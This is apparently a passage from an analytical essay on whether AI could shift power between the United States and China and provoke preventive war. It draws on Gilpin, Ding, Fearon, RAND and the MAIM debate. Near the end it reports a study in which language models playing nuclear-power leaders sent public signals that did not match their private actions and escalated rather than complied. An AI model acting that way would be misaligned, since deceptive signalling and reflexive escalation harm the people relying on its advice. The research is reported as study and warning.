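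Pruet and colleagues ask whether a country with ten times its rival's computing capacity would make discoveries at a decisively faster pace. America's lead gives it a useful but limited advantage if AI's benefits rise gradually with computing power, but even a small lead could be very valuable if those benefits jump at certain thresholds. They give military planning as an example of a jump, because a side that can think a few moves further ahead can set traps that its opponent cannot see at all. They also consider a case in between, in which AI is extraordinary at a few things, such as cyber operations, and ordinary at others.

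OpenAI sells AI and would benefit if governments came to regard computing power as a vital national resource. The paper does not present this view as certain, however, and includes a reason for doubt from Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, who told its authors that AI's military effect depends mostly on whether armed forces can absorb it.

AI may also change which assets make a state powerful, as the rise of naval power did to Sparta's disadvantage in Gilpin's account. Researchers at CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, compare AI to industrialisation, which made coal and steel central to national power. They suggest that AI could favour authoritarian states that already collect a great deal of data on their citizens. It is not yet clear whether surveillance data, computing power or factories will matter most, and China is much better supplied with factories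 than with advanced chips.

### Inventing first or spreading widely

In the usual explanation of how technology changes the ranking of states, a country that dominates a fast-growing new industry, or "leading sector", earns monopoly-like profits and turns them into wider power. Gilpin similarly describes industrial leadership passing from British textiles to German chemicals and American cars. If AI works this way, the country with the best models and chips should gain most.

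Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disagrees. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that the country that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely through its economy gains the most, even if another country invented it. Spreading a technology this widely takes decades and many competent engineers, so systems for training engineers matter more than a few brilliant inventors. In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2025), Drezner, Wei and colleagues reviewed the book for the journal *Asia Policy*, and Ding replied.

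Ding's evidence comes mainly from three industrial revolutions. In the first, Britain had a large class of mechanical and civil engineers, and institutions that connected them with scientists and entrepreneurs, so mechanisation spread through many industries. In the second, Germany had the leading chemists, but the United States spread machine tools and interchangeable parts more widely and overtook Britain in productivity. In the third, Japan dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s and seemed likely to overtake the United States. It never did. Ding argues that this was because computers spread faster and further through the American economy, which then had a productivity boom in the 1990s.

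The Japanese case is the most useful because the two theories predict different results. Leading-sector theory predicts a Japanese rise that did not happen. David Kang, one of the reviewers, has a simpler explanation for this, that Japan had too few people. Ding answers that the challenge was real, since in the early 1990s Japan's income per head peaked at around 85 percent of America's and its total output at 71 percent. Those two figures cannot come from the same measure. A country with about half of America's population and 85 percent of its income per head has an economy about 42 percent as large, and the 71 percent figure reflects a very strong yen. Kang is therefore right that diffusion alone does not explain why Japan's economy stayed smaller, and Ding's theory is safer as an explanation of why American productivity pulled ahead.

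Kang's point also applies to China, which has about four times America's population and could match America's output with a quarter of the income per head. Ding replies that power depends on efficiency as well as size, because a large population also costs a lot to feed, care for and police.

Under Ding's theory, the United States has an advantage in AI that doesn't depend on its lead in models. China does well on research spending, scientific papers and patents, but Ding finds it weaker at training software engineers and its businesses slower to adopt new technology. He thinks Washington worries too much about leaks, and that turning away Chinese students would shrink America's supply of AI engineers.

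The other objections in Drezner and colleagues concern the theory's usefulness as a guide today. Daniel Drezner objects that it identifies general-purpose technologies mainly in hindsight, and that no politician can plan a transition set in motion decades in advance. Ding points out that patent data can identify some of these technologies early. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen want to know in advance which kinds of training system work, because otherwise we may call a system effective only because diffusion happened. They also note that governments sometimes deliberately block diffusion. These objections are reasonable, and three historical cases are not many, but these problems limit the theory's use for forecasting more than they support the leading-sector account.

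Export controls seem less misguided under Ding's theory than his own remarks suggest. Running a trained model also takes computing power, so a shortage of chips could slow AI's spread through Chinese offices and factories as well as the training of new models. RAND likewise expects America's larger computing capacity to be a major driver of economic transformation if the country uses it well. Smaller and cheaper models would reduce the effect of a chip shortage.

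### If AI speeds up its own development

Ding's cases all involve technologies that people had to improve and install. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI is different because it can replace workers and help reproduce itself. If AI can do much of the work of the engineers who would otherwise install it, a country that trains engineers poorly might catch up in a few years, where it once would have taken decades.

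Self-improvement could also make invention matter more. Suppose AI capability, on some suitable scale, doubles every year. A rival six months behind then has about 70 percent of the leader's capability. If AI research accelerates until capability doubles every two months, the same six-month lag leaves the rival with an eighth. Pruet and colleagues observe that AI's abilities in mathematics, coding and other tasks have tended to improve together, so the first country to cross one important threshold may be the first to cross many. But faster research might also help the rival copy the leader, and its lag might shrink from six months to one month.

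Much of the economy would still change slowly. Power stations take years to build, hospitals and armies have rules about who may make decisions, and a better factory still has to be built after it is designed. The historical pattern therefore seems most likely to break in software and research, where AI can do most of the work itself, and least likely to break where someone has to build or reorganise something. Faster progress in software and research favours the United States at present, while the continuing need to build things means China's strength in manufacturing could still matter.

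### Three outcomes in Gilpin's terms

AI could renew the dominant power's strength, speed the challenger's rise, or move power away from states. The table covers the first two possibilities by extending the earlier illustrative example, in which the rival starts at half the leader's size and the cost of upholding the order starts at 6 percent of the leader's output and grows 4 percent a year.

| Effect of AI | Leader's growth | Rival's growth | Years to parity | Cost of the order at parity, as share of leader's economy |
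|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 5% | 24 | 9.6% |
| Lifts the leader only | 4% | 5% | 72 | 6.0% |
| Lifts the rival only | 2% | 7% | 14 | 7.9% |
| Lifts both equally | 4% | 7% | 24 | 6.0% |

If AI renewed American power, it would contradict Gilpin's expectation that dominant powers eventually run out of innovation and the next burst begins elsewhere. The AI burst began largely in the United States. If AI doubled American growth and did nothing for China, China would reach economic parity almost half a century later than otherwise, and the United States could pay for defence without cutting investment. But China's AI models are only months behind, so it is hard to see why only the American economy would benefit.

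If AI raises annual growth in both economies by two percentage points, parity comes after about 24 years, just as it would without AI. This changes little for power-transition theory but a good deal for Gilpin's, because the leader's economy now grows as fast as the cost of the order, and its burden stays at 6 percent. But if competition in AI weapons made the cost grow by 6 percent a year instead of 4, the burden would again reach about 9.5 percent by the time of parity.

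China would gain relative to the United States if it spread AI through its economy faster, particularly in manufacturing, or if copying remained much cheaper than inventing. As a latecomer, China can adopt what works after American companies have paid for the expensive experiments. Its shortage of chips is the main reason to doubt this outcome. Pruet and colleagues add that if reaching the important thresholds takes far more computing power than anyone has yet used, only the United States and perhaps China could do it.

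If those thresholds turn out to be cheap to reach, small groups could acquire dangerous capabilities, and power might move away from states altogether, which would be systems change in Gilpin's sense. Building on Gilpin's distinction, He, the political scientist T. V. Paul and their colleagues think AI could strengthen companies, campaigning organisations and rich individuals. Their example is the satellite network Starlink, which gives a private company decisive influence over critical infrastructure. Private investment in AI is also large compared with military research spending. Pruet and colleagues report that private investment in American AI exceeded $100 billion in 2024, while the Pentagon's entire research and development budget for 2025 was about $140 billion.

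He and his colleagues nevertheless consider a full change of this kind "distant, though no longer inconceivable". Washington and Beijing still behave like rival states, and both want to use AI to strengthen their own control. He and his colleagues also doubt that either country could soon monopolise a decisive AI weapon, because advanced technology spreads too fast. The export controls support their caution about corporate power, because Nvidia designs the chips that both countries want, but the American government decides which ones it may sell to China.

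## Whether a shift in power caused by AI could lead to preventive war

Many historians agree with Gilpin that a declining state has a reason to fight early. A. J. P. Taylor thought every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 had started as a preventive war. But expected decline does not explain war by itself. War does great harm to both sides, and a rising state does not want to be attacked while it is still weak, so it should be willing to make concessions to keep the peace. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asked what stops the two states from making that deal.

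Fearon explained preventive war as a commitment problem, in which both states would prefer a bargain to war but the rising state cannot credibly promise to keep it. Once it is stronger, it will want a share that matches its new strength, and no world government can make it keep its word. War can follow even if neither state misjudges the other's strength. The declining state may not even expect an attack, because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. Fearon's example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but with Saudi Arabia's oil as well as Kuwait's it could have demanded large concessions.

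### A two-period example

Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. The declining state would win a war now with probability p1 and a war later with probability p2. It loses value c by fighting, and it values the second period at δ times the first. If the states are still at peace in the second period, they divide the prize in proportion to their chances of winning a war then, so the declining state gets p2. A state that wins a war now keeps the whole prize in both periods.

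Fighting now is worth p1(1 + δ) − c to the declining state. The most its rival can offer today is the whole prize, so peace is worth at most 1 + δp2. The declining state therefore fights if

δ(p1 − p2) > (1 − p1) + c

The left side is what the declining state loses later by waiting. The right side is what it gives up today by risking a war when it could have had the whole prize, plus the cost of the war. The table uses δ = 0.9.

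| Case | p1 | p2 | c | Value of war | Value of best peace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large fall, cheap war | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.42 | 1.27 | War |
| Large fall, costlier war | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.22 | 1.27 | Peace |
| Smaller fall, cheap war | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.42 | 1.54 | Peace |

Even in the first case, both states would do better with a deal that gave the declining state 80 percent of the prize in each period. That deal would be worth 1.52 to the declining state, more than it expects from war, and the rising state would get as much as it expects from war without suffering the losses of one. But by the second period the rising state would have a 70 percent chance of winning a war, so it would have no reason to settle for 20 percent of the prize.

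Whether a shift in power leads to war depends on its speed as well as its size. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) showed that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the states save by staying at peace. If war destroys a tenth of the prize and both states are very patient, the critical shift is about 11 percentage points per period. A 50-point fall in the declining state's power is therefore enough for war if it happens in one period, but not if it is spread evenly over ten, because the rising state can then compensate its rival a little at a time.

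Powell also considered bargains over things that are themselves sources of power, such as the Golan Heights. If each small concession shifts power only slightly, the states can keep adjusting without a war. This can fail when a single concession, such as a mountain pass, causes a large shift in power. Exports of AI chips raise a similar problem because they add to the buyer's future power. Bargaining over them would be much more dangerous if reaching a certain amount of computing power caused a jump in military capability.

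In another of Powell's explanations, a state attacks because deterring its rival forever would cost more than removing the threat. This is closer to Gilpin's account, in which the hegemon's costs keep rising.

Nuclear weapons raise the cost of war, which is the right side of the inequality. In the two-period example, the left side can never exceed 0.9, so no shift in power justifies a war that costs more than that. If a nuclear exchange would cost 20 times the prize, a 5 percent risk of one adds 1 to the cost of war, which is enough to rule out preventive war.

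However, a two-period model leaves out most of the future. If the declining state is certain to lose everything after the first period, it needs about a 58 percent chance of victory to justify a war whose damage is 0.1. If the prize recurs forever and the loss is permanent, about 11 percent is enough. Adding the same nuclear risk raises the threshold to only 21 percent. A leader who believes that second place in AI is permanent might therefore accept risks that would otherwise make no sense.

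### RAND's assessment

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), applies this kind of reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. According to *Import AI 430*, a newsletter on AI research (Clark, 2025), the analysis rests on four variables: the nature of the expected shift in power, how well different preventive strategies would work, what they would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

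The first three correspond roughly to terms in the example. The fourth concerns the example's assumption that the stronger state will use its strength to demand more. RAND counts excessive demands as well as armed attack, as Fearon's argument implies it should. The danger is greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, particularly if they also expect the change to be fast and the first mover's lead to last. Slow adoption reduces the danger because it gives a state that is behind time to catch up.

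After working through three scenarios, Burdette and Demelash concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They thought a state would be more likely to start a war to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, makes the same comparison for preventive attacks, which could include strikes that do not lead to a full war.

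The two-period example suggests one reason for the difference. A state that has a monopoly may be very likely to win now, and its technology may let it attack with less harm to itself. A state trying to prevent a monopoly may be no stronger than its rival, and in the example, war makes sense only with good odds of victory. But this reason is much weaker if the loss of power would be permanent, because even a state with poor odds might then fight.

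AI could also change which state has reason to fear losing power. If it made the United States grow faster than China, the hegemon would be the rising state, and China would have a motive for preventive attack. The United States would have that motive if China were about to end a US monopoly on AGI. Fearon's argument covers both cases because it depends only on which state expects to lose power.

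Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher, points out in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that China might prefer to spy on American companies rather than attack them, and then put their research to use more effectively. An attack would disrupt the research China wanted to copy. Spying looks realistic while Chinese models are only months behind, but it would lose its appeal if China expected that gap to widen suddenly.

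### The case for greater danger

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, considered preventive action much more likely. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argued that rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance, using methods that could range from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and said that it already described the position of the leading AI powers.

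Hendrycks and Khoja extended the argument in AI Frontiers. They thought a state with sole access to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, could probably dominate its rivals completely, and that American promises to use it peacefully would not reassure Russia. This is an extreme form of Fearon's commitment problem. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* explicitly connects the two and finds a significant risk of war before any state gets superintelligence.

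Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman started from similar premises but concluded in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race for superintelligence is self-defeating. The main reason to race is that superintelligence might give the winner a decisive military advantage, but that prospect also gives the losing side a reason to attack before the race ends. They therefore favoured cooperation to avoid the race.

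All these arguments depend on what rivals expect. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* assesses the case for MAIM. The first premise is that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. The case also requires China to prefer the risks of an attack to that outcome, and to believe that an attack would work.

Michael Mazarr of RAND doubts that an attack would work. He argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also thinks intelligence about a rival's progress would be too unreliable to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack.

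These objections weaken the case for MAIM as a system of deterrence more than the claim that a state might attack. Deterrence needs a threat the other side believes and a line it can recognise, and MAIM has neither. A frightened government could still try to destroy a few important sites, even if the attack delayed its rival by only a year. Data centres are already military targets. Iran bombed Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026.

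Covert sabotage is more likely than a missile attack because the attacker loses less by trying it and the victim may not be able to prove who did it. Mueller notes that defences deter very little when an attacker loses almost nothing by trying. But sabotage that is subtle enough to stay hidden will often do only limited damage.

### How much a first mover could gain

Fearon argues in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that AI could break the nuclear stalemate only if it let one side destroy the other's nuclear weapons before they could be used, or provided a nearly perfect defence against them. He considers both unlikely.

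A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at nearly the same time. If an attacker had a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 independent targets, it would have only a 37 percent chance of destroying them all. The attacker could not rehearse the operation against the real enemy, so it could not be confident in its estimate of the odds. The defender could make the strike harder by adding decoys, moving weapons at random and disconnecting command systems from outside networks.

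Defence is no easier, since a state that could not get missiles through could smuggle bombs into the enemy's country or send them by underwater drone. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, as Pruet and colleagues fear it might, states could move them to large inland lakes. Fearon admits that these precautions would fail against AI that could control the minds of a country's generals, but he doubts that nuclear weapons would be the main problem in that case.

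Hendrycks and Khoja rely less on any one weapon than on how fast a state with superintelligence could produce new ones. That is a better argument than a prediction of perfect missile defence, because an opponent that has countered one weapon may soon face another. Fearon answers that even a brilliant design needs factories, testing and trained soldiers. These take time to arrange, which gives the other side time to respond if it notices. He concedes that AI could make a first strike more likely to succeed and that the countermeasures could themselves be dangerous. But he worries more about mutual fear during a crisis than about a planned attack in peacetime.

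Nuclear weapons also weaken the assumption that the stronger state gets a bigger share. Fearon compares conventional war to wrestling, where strength usually decides the result, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, where each side bids by accepting more risk. The side that cares more can win even if it is weaker. North Korea has about 2 percent of China's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion. In the two-period example, if a declining state's chance of winning a conventional war fell to 0.3 but its nuclear weapons let it keep 0.6 of the prize, the result would be the peaceful third case in the table.

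Conventional military advantages could still matter in a conflict over Taiwan or over countries without nuclear weapons. In the essay *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, Weisiger (2025) thinks these advantages would be smaller than enthusiasts expect. Good opponents make themselves unpredictable, so even a perfect strategist would sometimes lose. Germany's brilliant defeat of France in 1940 was a gamble that could have ended with the German army surrounded. AI might have found the best gamble available without making it safe. Weisiger also points to Ukraine, where each improvement in drones has quickly led to new jamming equipment and nets, and the side with better machines must keep replacing them.

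Weisiger is convincing about quick victories between advanced armies. His argument that AGI would have blind spots is weaker because it extrapolates from the reasoning failures of 2025 models. He also says little about a lead built over years of faster growth, although such a slow shift leaves more room for bargaining.

### Whether rivals could see the shift coming

A state fights a preventive war only if it believes that power is shifting, and that belief may be wrong. The United States, for example, invaded Iraq in 2003 partly over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. Levy argues that limited shifts in power are most likely to provoke an attack when they cross an important military threshold, and that acquiring nuclear weapons is the clearest example. AI has no equivalent of a first nuclear test, which makes it harder for a state to decide when to attack and harder for its rival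 to reassure it that no such threshold has been crossed.

Sarah Kreps argues in Kreps and colleagues that a long period of uncertainty before AGI is the greatest danger, because governments may misjudge one another. She thinks a faster and more transparent race could therefore be more stable. Miles Brundage replies that competition encourages companies and governments to neglect safety, and he warns that a state may feel it has to strike if it thinks its nuclear deterrent is about to fail. The two-period example supports Brundage on speed and Kreps on transparency, but a race that is both fast and transparent will be hard to achieve because competitors in a fast race have good reasons to keep secrets.

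What leaders believe may matter more than what AI can do. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants recommended how the American government should respond to AGI. Those who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, and their proposals would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. Weisiger likewise thinks that military AI will be destabilising only if leaders believe exaggerated claims about it. This is less reassuring than he suggests, because companies and officials who want more money for AI have a reason to exaggerate.

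Time pressure also affected the results in *AI Arms and Influence*, where Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers, partly to test whether they would behave as power-transition theory predicts for rising and declining states. One country had better technology, while the other had stronger conventional forces and a leader who tolerated risk. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, totaling 329 turns, across seven kinds of crisis, including fear of a first strike and threats to a regime's survival. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear attack.

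Twelve of the games had a deadline, which can put a player in the position of a state that believes time favours its rival. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but 75 percent of those with a deadline, while Claude's win rate fell from 100 percent to 33 percent. Each percentage is based on only a few games. The models responded to threats by escalating more often than by complying, and none chose accommodation or withdrawal, although some reduced the level of violence.

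The games show how these models reason when they play national leaders, not how states act. Real governments do sometimes retreat, as the Soviet Union did in 1989. The results are more directly useful as a warning to any government that might take advice from a language model during a crisis.

### Promising restraint

A country can discourage a preventive attack by making it less useful. RAND's analysis recommends dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends that the United States prepare defences against its rivals' new military uses of AI. These measures would be useful whichever country was ahead. But protecting American data centres would remove China's means of stopping a project it feared. Mueller acknowledges that a country cannot maximise both its own protection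 and the reassurance its vulnerability gives rivals.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider whether the United States could instead make China less afraid of losing. They define restraint as a decision not to threaten other countries' survival even if AI made it easy to do so. They argue that restraint is in America's own interest, and note that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability even when this made it less able to win a nuclear war.

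A public promise is the simplest method, and it works if breaking the promise would have serious consequences for the government that made it. Patell and Guest see two difficulties. First, AI might make the United States so powerful that those consequences would look trivial, so an aggressive government could promise restraint, wait until it had the advantage, and then attack. Second, American intentions could change, because a new president might not feel bound by the old one's promise and power itself might make leaders more ambitious. Ordinary political penalties would probably be too small, since American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country gained from it.

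It would be more convincing for the United States to make domination very difficult even for itself. Patell and Guest call such measures foreclosure guarantees. The options they discuss include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications for AI models, and using hardware to keep AI systems from having certain capabilities. Rivals would still need some way to check that these measures were in place. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in Kreps and colleagues, explain that this is hard because civilian and military AI are often the same technology, so inspectors would need access to a country's military and commercial secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to enforce standards that make military systems recognisable.

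Patell and Guest concede that their measures probably would not completely reassure China if it were certain that the United States would gain overwhelming power and wanted to use it. They think real leaders would be much less certain, and might expect any American advantage to be temporary. If the declining state in the table's first case is unsure whether its share will fall from 0.8 to 0.3 or stay at 0.8, it fights only when it thinks the fall is more than two-thirds likely. Even a promise that it only half believes could therefore be enough to prevent a war.
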